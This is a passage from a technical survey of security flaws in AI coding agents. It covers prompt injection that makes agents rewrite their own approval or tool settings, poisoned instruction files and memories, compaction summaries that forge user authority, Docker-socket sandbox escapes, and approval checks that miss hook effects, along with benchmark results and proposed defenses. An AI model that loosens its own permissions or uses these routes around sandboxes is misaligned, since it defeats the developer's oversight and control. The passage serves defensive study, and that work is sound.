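An early public case involved GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Copilot's agent could edit a settings file in the workspace, including a setting that let its later commands run without approval. Prompt injection could lead the agent to make that edit. Copilot saved the change directly to disk, so the developer had no chance to review it first. Microsoft published the advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025. It gave the flaw a severity score of 7.8 and fixed it in that month's updates, including Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12.

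After the edit, the permission check still worked as its programmers intended. It allowed the commands because its settings permitted them. The flaw was that the agent could write those settings. Rehberger later reported that one coding agent may be able to alter another agent's settings.

Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS) with a built-in agent, had a related flaw a year later. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a bulletin published on 2 June, attributes it to insufficient restrictions on the agent's file-writing tool. Instructions from an outsider could lead the agent to write to what AWS calls "execution-sensitive paths", such as the file that defines editor tasks. The editor could then run commands when someone opened the folder. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.11 and offered no workaround for earlier versions, all of which were affected. It credited the security company Cymulate.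 Tenable's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) lists a CVSS version 3 severity score of 8.8.

The Copilot flaw let the agent loosen the rules for its own later commands, while the Kiro flaw let the agent make the editor start a program. In both cases, ordinary code acted on the file, so the file's effect did not depend on a model following its contents.

Adversa AI's monthly roundup, *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026), lists another Kiro case among July's findings, in which Kiro rewrote its own tool-server settings after reading hidden text on a web page. AWS's June bulletin doesn't mention tool servers, so this may be a separate flaw. A tool-server list deserves the same protection as permission settings because adding an entry can start a program and give the agent new tools.

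### Instruction files

Harnesses deliberately give instruction files special weight. NVIDIA explains that Codex and similar tools treat AGENTS.md as trusted context, like other project configuration. Its red team simulated a project with a malicious library to examine what happens when a dependency can write or modify these files during a build. Reviewing the instruction file before the build would not reveal such a change.

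At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described an automated workflow in OpenAI's own repository that ran Codex in two passes over a shared workspace. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that an attacker could use the first pass to write malicious instructions to AGENTS.md. The second pass had more privileges and loaded the file as trusted.

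The second pass already had the extra privileges, so the file only had to influence how the model used them. This makes the case a delayed confused-deputy attack in which the deputy is an agent.

OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, it also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Witts says all the vulnerabilities in the talk have been patched, but Underhill reports that the researchers warned that other organizations with similar multi-pass workflows may still be vulnerable. As with build artifacts, anyone copying the fix also has to check what passes between the jobs.

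An instruction file can also reach a session from outside any project. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a report that Forever Security published on 22 October. The company found an AGENTS.md file planted in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever says it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran.

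Coding agents read instruction files from the folder where the user starts them, and the Downloads folder collects files from many sources. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* reports that about half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in that folder. Those customers may not be typical developers. In the company's own tests, which used files prepared for the purpose, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Forever could not determine whether a person, a browser or another agent had put the original AGENTS.md file in Downloads.

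### How outside text enters memory

The agent may itself save an outsider's text to memory during ordinary work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may have a standing policy of saving whatever seems useful, and decide that new material is useful. The harness may condense a long conversation and save the result. Finally, the agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a *skill*.

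In the last three, a model decides what to store. Dash and colleagues note that policies for saving are often vague, covering only "relevant or important" information, and that typically nothing checks an entry after the model decides to save it and before it is written. A poisoned skill can also become more entrenched, because some agents revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed.

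Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. It assumes an attacker who cannot access the memory directly but can plant content in a web page, email, file or tool result. Each test has two sessions. In the first, the agent does an ordinary task that involves the planted content, and a judge model then checks whether the attacker's message is in memory. In the second, the user asks about a related subject, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects that message.

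Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes Agent with the same language model. In the table, "saved" is the share of all tests in which the message entered memory. "Later effect" is the share of those successful writes that influenced the second session.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: saved | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
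| Instruction that depends on the user's reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeated claim that survives summarizing | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of an earlier success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a saved skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that succeeded at both stages. Averaged over the types of content, this share is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

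Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how the harnesses handle memory. Hermes saves information more readily and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent searches for it, so a poisoned entry may never reach the model. Both agents used the same model, so the harness is the likely cause. But the two products differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each feature contributed.

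The rates may not carry over to other models because the study used only GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web-browsing tests, the content also arrived in a block labeled as untrusted instead of through the agent's normal tools.

The outsider in these tests has no access to the user's files or accounts. The later session becomes a confused deputy if it uses its own access to do what the outsider wants, even if it has no more privileges than the first session. The risk increases when a restricted session writes memory that a less restricted one reads.

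### Why injection filters miss many memory attacks

Dash and colleagues also tested four prompt injection detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. It detected 84% of attacks with recognizable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those written to resemble ordinary facts or experiences.

Additional training helped little. PIGuard, a smaller detector, improved from 38% to 48% overall after training on memory attacks, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. An adapted version of PromptArmor did slightly worse than the original. A false statement about a company's network policy may contain no command, so a detector would have to know the real policy to recognize the statement as false.

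Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may save, and checks on entries before and after they enter memory. In Alder, such a rule might let the agent record which command runs the tests but not which actions the developer has approved. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a stricter design that treats new memories as untrusted candidates. The software running the agent decides which to promote to trusted memory, which contains only structured entries with little authority. The paper acknowledges that this makes memory less expressive than free-form notes.

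Experience with such designs is limited. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes defenses against memory poisoning as an emerging area with little dedicated work. A narrow format also can't guarantee that an entry is true. An attacker could still put a false test command in the correct field, and the sandbox would have to limit any damage from running it.

### Summaries that lose track of who said what

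When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, many harnesses use *compaction*, which replaces the earlier messages with a model-written summary. Before compaction, each message has a label showing whether it came from the user, the model or a tool. The summary combines material from all three under a single label.

Suppose the Alder agent suggests upgrading a date library and the developer ignores the suggestion. The summary might list the upgrade as remaining work. If Alder inserts that summary as a user message, the agent's idea looks like the developer's request. A Codex user reported a similar mistake in August 2026. Without any attacker involved, a summary had presented the assistant's plan as something the user had authorized.

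Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, observed 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The compaction code of eight other harnesses does the same.

A compaction summary is persuasive state if only the model reads it, and policy state if a permission check reads it too. Fei and colleagues examined the second case with Progent, a system that derives a list of permitted tools and arguments from the user's request before the agent acts. For example, a user might ask a banking agent for March's spending, and one of the transactions might contain text telling the agent to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user didn't ask for one. After compaction, however, the summary may describe the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then treats this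 as a request from the user and permits the payment.

Progent normally derives its policy once per session, so a later summary would not change it. Fei and colleagues had it derive a new policy for each request, because the fixed one blocked most later work. In their two-task sessions, the agent completed the second task 7 times out of 60 with a fixed policy and 41 times out of 60 with a new one. The results therefore apply to a modified Progent, although some deployed systems also check each action against the user's messages.

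One experiment tested whether the summary's label mattered or only its text. When the summary appeared as a user message, the new policy allowed additional actions in 21 of 30 runs and named the attacker's account in 16. When the same text appeared as a tool result, the policy did not change in any of 28 runs.

In another experiment, the problem occurred even though the user had clearly stated the correct account. The user gave the agent their landlord's account number, then asked it what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and listed a different account as plain data, with no instruction to the agent. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or in 59% of cases when a stronger model derived the policy. Policies derived from the user's own messages never allowed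 it.

These percentages measure what the policy permitted, and an agent might not use every permission it has. When Fei and colleagues ran an agent under the policies derived from summaries, it paid the wrong account in 33 of 80 runs.

### What a permission check can learn from text

Summaries sometimes warn about the attacker's text. When that text was an instruction, recent OpenAI models marked it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's identifier, such as an account number. Claude Code's own summaries recorded an injected payment as an instruction the agent had declined, and the resulting policies left the account out. Warnings were much rarer when the attacker's text looked like an ordinary record.

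Fei and colleagues prove that this is a general limit for any permission check that has only the text to go on. Let *p(legitimate)* be the probability that the check allows an action when a genuine source wrote the relevant record, and *p(forged)* the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

*p(legitimate) − p(forged) ≤ TV*

TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how well anyone could tell genuine records from forged ones. It is 0 if the two follow the same pattern and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if TV is 0.1 and the check accepts 95% of genuine rent notices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. A better summary or a more capable model cannot overcome this limit, because neither can supply the missing information about who wrote the record.

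The check therefore needs information from outside the text. OpenAI's Codex has a reviewer model, Guardian, that compares proposed actions with what the user authorized. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues tested Guardian before and after this change, using summaries they had altered to contain a false request from the user. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 harmful calls, and the later version approved none. These numbers are small, and each version approved 2 of 33 similar calls when the summary was unaltered.

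Fei and colleagues propose a stricter "gate" that gives the permission check only the user's own messages, while the agent still reads the summary. The harness authenticates each message when it arrives, and the gate releases the full list to the check in its original order. If a message is missing or altered, the gate releases nothing and the check permits no action.

In 40 attacked test runs with the summary as a user message, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded without the gate and none with it. The agent completed 13 of the user's tasks with the gate and 9 without it, compared with 27 when there was no compaction. So compaction made the agent less useful, but the gate did not. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed sessions and have not yet built it into a working product.

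The gate also cannot determine whether a document deserves the user's trust. If the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives, whoever wrote the notice chooses the account. The permission check then has to establish who that was, and an authentic record of the user's request doesn't contain that information.

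## Local daemons, and the dispute over what counts as a vulnerability

Saved settings and memories take effect only when something reads them later. A daemon, which is a background service with its own authority, acts immediately on requests from an agent that can contact it.

The daemon runs outside the sandbox, so the limits on the agent's processes don't apply to anything it does for the agent. This makes it an ordinary confused deputy, and the attack works immediately, without a stored file. Blocking the connection to the daemon would help, but protecting the workspace's settings files would not.

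Developers' computers run many such services. Cohen and colleagues list build daemons, language servers, device emulators, local databases and Docker Desktop. In another example, a Linux program running inside Windows starts a Windows program by passing the request to the Windows side. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's sandbox blocks the connection that carries those requests.

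### The container daemon and its socket

A *container* runs a program with its own set of files, isolated from most of the machine. Docker's daemon builds and starts containers. Other programs reach the daemon through a *Unix socket*, a connection point that looks like a file and has ordinary file permissions.

Suppose the date-parsing test needs a database, which the project runs in a container. The developer lets the Alder agent contact Docker's daemon so that it can run the test. The agent still can't write to the developer's home folder directly, but it can ask the daemon for a container that shares the folder and change the files from there. An overeager agent might do this even without an attacker.

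According to Docker, its daemon lets a container share any folder on the host, including the top folder of the file system, and change its contents without limit. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users control the daemon. Docker's *Advanced configurations* applies this advice to agents, warning that an agent given the daemon's socket has full access to a daemon with administrator-level privileges.

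The socket's permissions control only whether a program can contact the daemon. A program with access can make any request, unless a broker filters its requests. Docker also has an optional "rootless" mode, in which the daemon runs without administrator rights. This protects the system's files, but a daemon running under the developer's account can still access the developer's files.

Hardy's compiler overwrote a billing file that the user could name but had no permission to write to. Docker's daemon can similarly open a folder that the agent names but can't write to itself. In both cases, a program uses its own authority to act on a name that someone else chose. Gallo's definition also fits the daemon more easily than it fit the build script, because the agent sends the daemon an actual request.

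Tymshare gave the compiler its license so that it could write statistics, and nobody intended users to benefit from it. Docker, by contrast, intends anyone who controls the daemon to have its full authority. The agent's request is therefore authorized under Docker's rules, and the daemon behaves correctly in carrying it out, even though the harness's rules forbid the agent to change those files. The mistake lies in forbidding the agent to write outside the workspace while letting it contact a service that will write there on request.

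Docker once had a more familiar confused-deputy problem. Before version 0.5.2, programs reached the daemon through a network address on the local machine, which exposed it to cross-site request forgery, the browser attack that Close traced to access lists. Docker moved to a Unix socket partly to prevent this, since file permissions can control access to a socket. But those permissions don't keep out a coding agent, because it normally runs under the developer's account.

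### Three answers to one report

The macOS sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI deny everything by default and then allow what the agent needs. This is stricter than Antigravity's sandbox, which allows everything except a list of known dangers. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, found that the stricter design still did not control what Docker would do for the agent. With network access on, an agent in any of the three products could use Docker Desktop to read and write the user's home folder.

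The network setting matters because macOS treats a connection to a Unix socket as network access. Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three vendors, and each answered differently.

| Product | Vendor's judgment | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | High-severity vulnerability | Fixed in 3.0.0, with an advisory and a CVE |
| Codex | Unintended, but dependent on the user's settings; "informational" | Paid for the report and declined a CVE |
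| Gemini CLI | Documented risk, so not a bug | No fix described |

A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of software flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) covers only Cursor's macOS editor before version 3.0.0. The flaw requires the agent to be running in Auto-Run Sandbox mode on a computer with Docker Desktop and a command-line tool for development containers. GitHub scored the flaw at 7.7 out of 10, and NVD published no score of its own.

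Some press coverage went further. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reported that the Docker problem had been resolved, without excluding any of the three products. The Next Web wrote that three vendors had issued patches, although by its own count the four tools came from only three vendors, and one of them, Google, had left two findings unpatched.

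The error probably comes from the overview by Cohen and colleagues, which lists the Docker finding in a single row for all three products and marks it as fixed. But the advisory it links to is Cursor's, and Lisichkin's detailed account describes a fix only for Cursor. The "Fixed" status in the earlier table of Pillar's findings therefore applies only to Cursor.

A small open-source project agreed with Cursor. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that, through version 1.15, automatically gave the agent access to Docker's socket. On 25 July a user reported this as a sandbox escape, and version 1.16.0 made the access opt-in the same day. OpenAI says Codex already works this way.

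### The user's choice

OpenAI's main defense, as it told Lisichkin, was that Codex denies access to Unix sockets unless the active profile explicitly allows a particular one. On this view, a developer who grants that access has moved the boundary, so an agent that uses the socket has not escaped it.

This position is reasonable. Many projects need Docker to run their tests, so a harness that always blocked it would push developers to turn the sandbox off. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work with Docker, and Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it. A vendor also can't prevent every bad result of a permission it has labeled risky.

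Whether the user really made this choice depends on the settings. OpenAI says Codex's network access is off by default, which supports its case. But in the older sandbox settings, the rule that denies sockets is part of a network proxy, a program that filters the agent's connections, and the proxy is also off by default. If the user turns on the network without the proxy, the agent has what OpenAI calls "unrestricted direct outbound access". Lisichkin reached Docker after turning on network access. A developer who turns on the network in those settings should therefore turn on the proxy too.

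A newer system gives OpenAI a better argument. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that block local services by default, and calls socket access a "local escape hatch" for tools such as Docker. The profiles are still in beta and do not combine with the older settings. If an older sandbox mode appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally ignores the chosen profile, so a user could set one up carefully and not get its protection.

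Even when the user does choose, what they think they are choosing matters. A developer may turn on network access so that the agent can download a library. That doesn't imply permission to rewrite the home folder, especially when users are separately told that the sandbox confines writes to the workspace. OpenAI's reviewers partly accepted this point, agreeing that crossing the workspace boundary was not intended behavior.

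Google relied on a different choice, the user's decision to trust a project. It classified both of Pillar's Antigravity reports, on the sandbox rules and the editor task file, as valid security vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit. For the sandbox rules, it said an attack would need social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing a hidden instruction.

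This argument also has some merit, because a flaw that works only after a person makes a mistake usually threatens fewer people than one that works automatically. According to The Next Web, Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk that coding agents introduce. Developers download unfamiliar projects as part of their job, and they can't inspect every file before asking an agent for help.

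ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports on GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. Like the two Antigravity findings, it depends on a malicious repository, yet Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it critical or high and fixed it. The Antigravity findings may well be harder to exploit, but the need for a malicious repository can't fully explain why Google rated them lower.

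### The need for an earlier attack

Vendors also argue that these attacks depend on an earlier failure, because someone must already have misled the agent or gained control of a program on the computer. In their view, treating each harmful result of prompt injection as a separate vulnerability would count one problem many times. As in Pillar's other demonstrations, Lisichkin gave the agent its instructions directly.

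The argument against counting something as a vulnerability is strongest when the attacker already has everything the attack would give them. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes such a dispute. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The security company Armadin found that a program on a Windows computer could misuse the service that manages the virtual machine to run commands inside it as administrator and remove the limits on network access. Armadin confirmed this in Claude Desktop for Windows 1.9255.2.0.

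Anthropic does not consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. A program running under the user's account can usually read that user's files without going through Cowork. The researchers are still concerned that security software may not detect activity inside the virtual machine. This could make an intrusion harder to notice, but it gives the attacker little new access to the user's files.

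Google dismissed a report about Antigravity's local language server because its policy excludes attacks that start on the same computer, according to Lumia Security's *The space race looking for security issues in Google’s Antigravity*.

In the Docker finding, the attacker starts with less access. The agent runs on the computer, but the sandbox forbids it to write outside the workspace, and it can use Docker to get around that limit. A rule that groups all local attacks together does not account for this restriction, even though sandboxes exist to separate programs on the same machine.

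The same reasoning answers the objection about prompt injection. Vendors offer sandboxes partly because they can't reliably prevent prompt injection. Anthropic promises in its documentation that the sandbox protects the system even if an attacker manages to manipulate Claude Code. Testing that promise requires assuming that the agent has been manipulated. How often attackers manage this affects how urgent it is to fix a flaw in the sandbox, but not whether the flaw exists.

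### Documented behavior

The Gemini CLI team did not consider the Docker finding a bug because the documentation already covered the risks. Docker's daemon also worked as Docker says it does. If vendors had to treat every documented limit as a vulnerability, they would have less reason to document limits, and users would learn less about the tools they run.

Documentation can support this defense only if it describes the relevant risk. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* explains that the default macOS profile confines writes to the project directory but allows network access and broad file reads. Its security notes add that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks" and recommend the most restrictive profile that allows the work. They do not mention that an agent with access to Docker could write outside the project. The guide even tells people who want sandboxing while running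 Gemini CLI inside a container to share the host's Docker socket with the container, and it gives no warning there about the authority the socket grants.

Anthropic's equivalent warning names Docker's socket and explains that allowing access to it would effectively grant access to the host system. With that information, a reader can decide whether running a database test is worth the risk. A reader of Google's general warning would have to know how Docker works to recognize the same risk.

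Even a clear warning doesn't stop a manipulated agent. It leaves the decision to the user, so it works best where dangerous access is off until the user asks for it.

OpenAI similarly held that Codex's two-pass workflow had worked as intended, even though the first pass could write instructions that the more privileged second pass trusted. Each pass did read its instruction file as designed. However, Underhill reports that the Black Hat researchers found their flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running default configurations. If OpenAI's own maintainers could combine two documented features unsafely, other users could hardly be expected to avoid doing so. OpenAI later changed its documentation, which at least warned them.

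Each feature of Hardy's compiler also worked as intended, but the billing records were still lost. "Working as intended" is a fair answer to a complaint about one component, but it doesn't address a complaint about what two components do together.

### What a CVE, a bounty and a score establish

A CVE gives a flaw a common name, so people can tell whether two advisories concern the same problem and which version fixes it. It shows that an organization authorized to assign CVEs accepted the flaw for the catalog, but not that anyone has exploited it. The absence of a CVE is even weaker evidence, because vendors have a large say in whether their own products receive one. Anyone searching the catalog for the Docker finding would see Cursor, which fixed it, and might conclude that Codex and Gemini CLI were never affected.

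A *bounty* is a payment for reporting a flaw, and whether a vendor pays one depends on its program's rules. Payment shows that the vendor found the report useful, but OpenAI paid for a finding that it classified as informational. Willison notes that Google's bounty page for Antigravity listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of its browser agent as "known issues", which made them ineligible for rewards. Google did not dispute that those problems were real, and a vendor may refuse to pay only because it already knew about a problem.

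A severity score depends on assumptions about the attack, so disagreement about those assumptions can lead to different scores. CVE-2026-26268 is another Cursor flaw, in which a manipulated agent could write Git settings that later ran outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed it in version 2.5. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records a score of 8.1, while the security company Intruder lists 9.9.

| Assumption | Score of 8.1 | Score of 9.9 |
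|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | High | Low |
| Privileges the attacker needs first | High | Low |
| Action needed from the user | None | None |
| Harm to secrecy, integrity and availability | High | High |

The damage is the same in both assessments, but they differ in how much has to go right for the attacker first. OpenAI, Google and the researchers disagree about the same point. Someone who thinks prompt injection is difficult will choose the inputs in the middle column, and someone who expects it to happen routinely will choose those on the right.

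Neither number gives the risk on a particular computer. Cursor's Docker flaw scored 7.7, but a developer without Docker Desktop was not exposed to it. A developer with Docker running and the network on could still be exposed through an agent whose vendor issued no CVE, and would learn more from checking whether the agent can reach Docker's socket than from looking up a score.

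## Approvals that do not cover everything that runs

A developer who lets an agent use Docker makes one broad decision in advance. An approval prompt asks for a narrower one, about a particular command, and it protects the developer only if the command then does what they thought they were accepting. *Approval Laundering*, a working draft that Yang Wang of Fudan University dated 22 September 2026, writes the assumption as an equation:

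*action approved = action executed*

A harness can make sure it runs exactly the command text the developer approved. But the command's effects also depend on the project's files and the state of the computer, and the approval prompt usually shows neither.

### A commit that includes more than the developer saw

Suppose the Alder agent has repaired the date parser and asks to commit the change. The approval prompt shows an ordinary `git commit` command with a short message. The developer has also edited rough notes in another tracked file but hasn't staged that edit. They expect the commit to contain only the repair, so they approve it.

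However, the project has a Git hook that adds every changed file to each commit. A colleague set it up long ago for convenience. When Alder runs the approved command, Git runs the hook, and the notes become part of the project's history. If someone later pushes the commit, everyone with access to the project can read the notes.

There was no attacker, and the agent ran the approved command exactly as written. Alder's sandbox would not have helped either, because the notes and Git's history are both in the workspace. Wang, whose draft opens with a similar example, points out that a classifier for dangerous commands would label this one harmless. A check on whether the agent had exceeded its task would also pass, since people expect a commit at the end of a repair.

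### Grants, calls and effects

People often approve a command before it exists. A developer might approve every command that starts the test runner, for example, whatever options follow. Wang therefore separates the approval, called a *grant* (G), from a later request by the agent, called a *candidate call* (c):

- *G = (principal, agent, session, tool, scope)*
- *c = (agent, session, tool, arguments)*

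The principal is the person who gave the approval. The scope is the command or pattern they approved, and the arguments are what the agent is now trying to run. The agent and session in G are the ones present when the person approved, while those in c are the ones making the request.

The *admissibility test*, written *D_G(c)*, is true if the call fits the grant. The call must use the same tool the user approved. If the user approved a complete command, the new command must match it character for character. If they approved a pattern, the new command must begin with the approved words. The agent and session must also be the same unless the user has explicitly extended the approval to others.

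A second test concerns what the command does. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the state of the computer when the command runs, including the installed hooks and the program that each command name refers to. *E(c, σ)* is the set of all the resulting effects, including those of any further programs the command starts. *Perm_G(c)* is the set of effects that the grant permits. Approval laundering occurs when the harness runs *c* without asking again and at least one of these is true:

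- *D_G(c)* is false, so the call does not fit the grant.
- *E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c)*, so at least one effect lies outside the permitted set.

The Alder commit passes the admissibility test because the text, tool, agent and session all match what was approved. It fails the second test because saving the notes is an effect the developer did not permit.

That verdict depends on the definition of *Perm_G(c)*. Wang includes whatever the approved text names or directly causes. Each experiment then chooses one effect in advance and excludes it if the command reaches it through something the text does not mention, such as a hook. An approved test run may still read its ordinary test files.

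One could object that a developer who commits to a project with hooks accepts the hooks too. The objection is fairly persuasive for the colleague who wrote the Alder hook, but less so for someone who downloaded the project yesterday. Wang did not ask users what they thought they were approving, and presents the definition as a policy chosen for the study.

The rule about sessions is easier to dispute. According to Anthropic, a user who approves a command and chooses not to be asked again creates a saved rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. A later session that relies on this saved rule uses a documented feature but fails Wang's admissibility test.

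### Six classes of failure

Wang divides the failures into six classes. Five each correspond to a part of the grant or call, and the sixth, *semantic laundering*, concerns whether the prompt describes the action faithfully. All the experiments used Claude Code 2.1.197 with one fixed model. The agent received an ordinary task, with no hostile instructions in its context.

Each experiment had 20 runs, but Wang excluded one run from each of two experiments because Claude Code exited with an error. The rate is the share of runs in which the chosen sign of failure appeared.

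| Class | What counted as a failure | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file that the approval did not name | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Argument | An approved commit included an extra file because of a hook | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
| Temporal | A saved approval, treated as belonging to an earlier session, still worked | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
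| Tool, different tool | The agent reached the network through the shell when the user had approved only web fetching | 0 of 19 | 0% | 0–17% |
| Tool, same name | An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Delegation | A sub-agent used an approval given to the main agent | 18 of 19 | 95% | 75–99% |
| Semantic | The description of a command omitted the name of a file it touched | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3–30% |

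The 100% rates are weak evidence about ordinary projects. For the scope experiment, Wang built a project whose test command reads the extra file, so any agent that ran the tests would produce the failure. The result shows that Claude Code did not check for this effect, but it does not show how many real projects contain such a script. Wang makes no claim about how often these failures occur elsewhere.

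The temporal experiment was even more artificial, because Wang wrote the saved approval into the settings before each run instead of recording a real approval in one session and using it in another. Given what Anthropic documents, the 100% rate mostly confirms that saved approvals persist.

The two tool experiments differ in what Claude Code could detect. It blocked every attempt to use the shell in place of the approved web tool, because the request named a different tool. In the other experiment, the request used the approved command name, and nothing in it showed which program the computer would start. Commey described this gap between names and objects. In one run, the model declined to write anything, reasoning that it should not use read permission to make a change. But the substituted program had already changed a file when the model ran it to read.

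The semantic rate is the one least closely tied to what it is meant to measure. A script checked whether each description mentioned the relevant file name. A description could mention the file and still mislead a reader about what would happen to it, and Wang did not test the descriptions on readers.

The scope and argument experiments have much the same cause, since in both an approved command starts another program that does something extra. Wang acknowledges the overlap. The classes are named for the part of the approval a person would have examined, so having six classes does not imply six independent mechanisms.

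### How little 20 runs can settle

The commit experiment is the closest to the Alder example. The extra file entered the commit in 9 of 20 runs, a rate of 45%. Wang calculated the interval with Wilson's method, which works better than the usual approximation for small samples. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

*[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ [1 + z²/n]*

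With *p* = 0.45 and *n* = 20, this gives (0.546 ± 0.238) ÷ 1.192, or 0.258 to 0.658. The data are therefore compatible with failure rates from about one run in four to nearly two in three, so they cannot establish whether the failure happens in more than half of runs. Even 200 runs at the same rate would leave an interval from 38% to 52%, and narrowing it to five points on either side would take about 380 runs.

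The interval also assumes that the runs were independent, but every run began with a summary of a previous session and instructions from plugins on Wang's computer in its context. Wang did not check whether the summaries were equivalent, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

The commit went through in nine of the 20 runs (45%), and each time the hook added the extra file. In ten others, the agent proposed a narrower commit that named particular files, and Claude Code refused it because the text did not match the approval. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit. The permission check therefore stopped the more careful commits and allowed the broader one. The 45% reflects how often the model happened to use the approved wording, and more runs would not change that. Another model or a slightly different task could change the rate considerably.

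Scoring mistakes matter in samples this small. Wang's first scoring program counted a run as safe if Claude Code had refused any command in it, even if the refusal came after the failure. Wang found the error while checking a sample of runs by hand, and correcting it raised the scope rate from 80% to 100%. Wang later agreed with the program on every run checked, but this is weak confirmation because Wang could see the program's verdict while judging each run.

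Wang also tried to repeat the study with Codex 0.154.0, but its unattended mode did not appear to expose approvals of individual calls to outside programs. Wang could not rule out a configuration problem. OpenAI describes a design that relies less on such approvals. In its automatic setting, Codex runs commands in the workspace without asking and requests approval for edits outside it or for network access. Wang's rates therefore apply to one version of one harness. They come from an unreviewed draft by a single author.

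### The Approval Token

Wang proposes the Approval Token, a defense that ties an approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and an expiry time. When the person approves an action, a separate program combines these values with a secret key to produce a short code, then stores the result outside the agent's conversation. Nobody can compute a valid code for different values without the key.

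Before each call, another program recomputes the code from the agent's current request. If it finds no matching token that is still valid, it blocks the call. For an approved pattern, the token contains the pattern instead of the arguments, since nobody yet knows the full command.

The first version of the token left out the agent and session, so a sub-agent repeating an approved command would have produced the same code as the main agent and passed the check. Wang added both values and tested the check on 118 recorded runs, which did not include the experiment with a substituted program.

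| Class | Failures without the token | Failures with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Temporal | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Scope | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Tool, different tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Semantic | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token stopped the delegation and temporal failures because the agent or session in the call differed from the one in the grant. It blocked the call in all six new live runs, three for each class.

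A hook leaves all seven values unchanged, including the approved person, agent, session, tool and command. Its extra effect occurs after the harness has handed the command over. A stronger code or a stricter comparison would not help, because the values already match. In a live run of the commit experiment, the token check correctly accepted the approved command, and the hook again added the extra file.

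The token check stopped one of the nine commit failures because it required an exact match and the agent had added a harmless status command after the approved commit. It did not detect the hook. Claude Code accepted the combined command. It may have done so because it split the command into parts and ran the read-only Git part without asking, which is how Anthropic's documentation describes a later version.

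Blocking a call can also block legitimate work. None of the six live sessions finished its task after the refusal, partly because of how the experiments were designed. In the delegation runs, for instance, the instructions told the main agent not to run the script itself. Wang has not tested whether the token can allow a reuse that the user wants while refusing one they don't. A product would need to make that distinction, because saved approvals are meant to spare people from answering the same question every day. It would also need to protect the secret key better than the prototype, which kept it in a file that the agent's own account could read.

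The harness could catch the hook only by examining the project when it asks for approval and working out what the command would do there. The Alder prompt could then warn that the commit would include the notes. Wang did not build such a check and describes it as an open problem. Predicting what an arbitrary script will do is hard, and a model that judged the prediction could also make mistakes.

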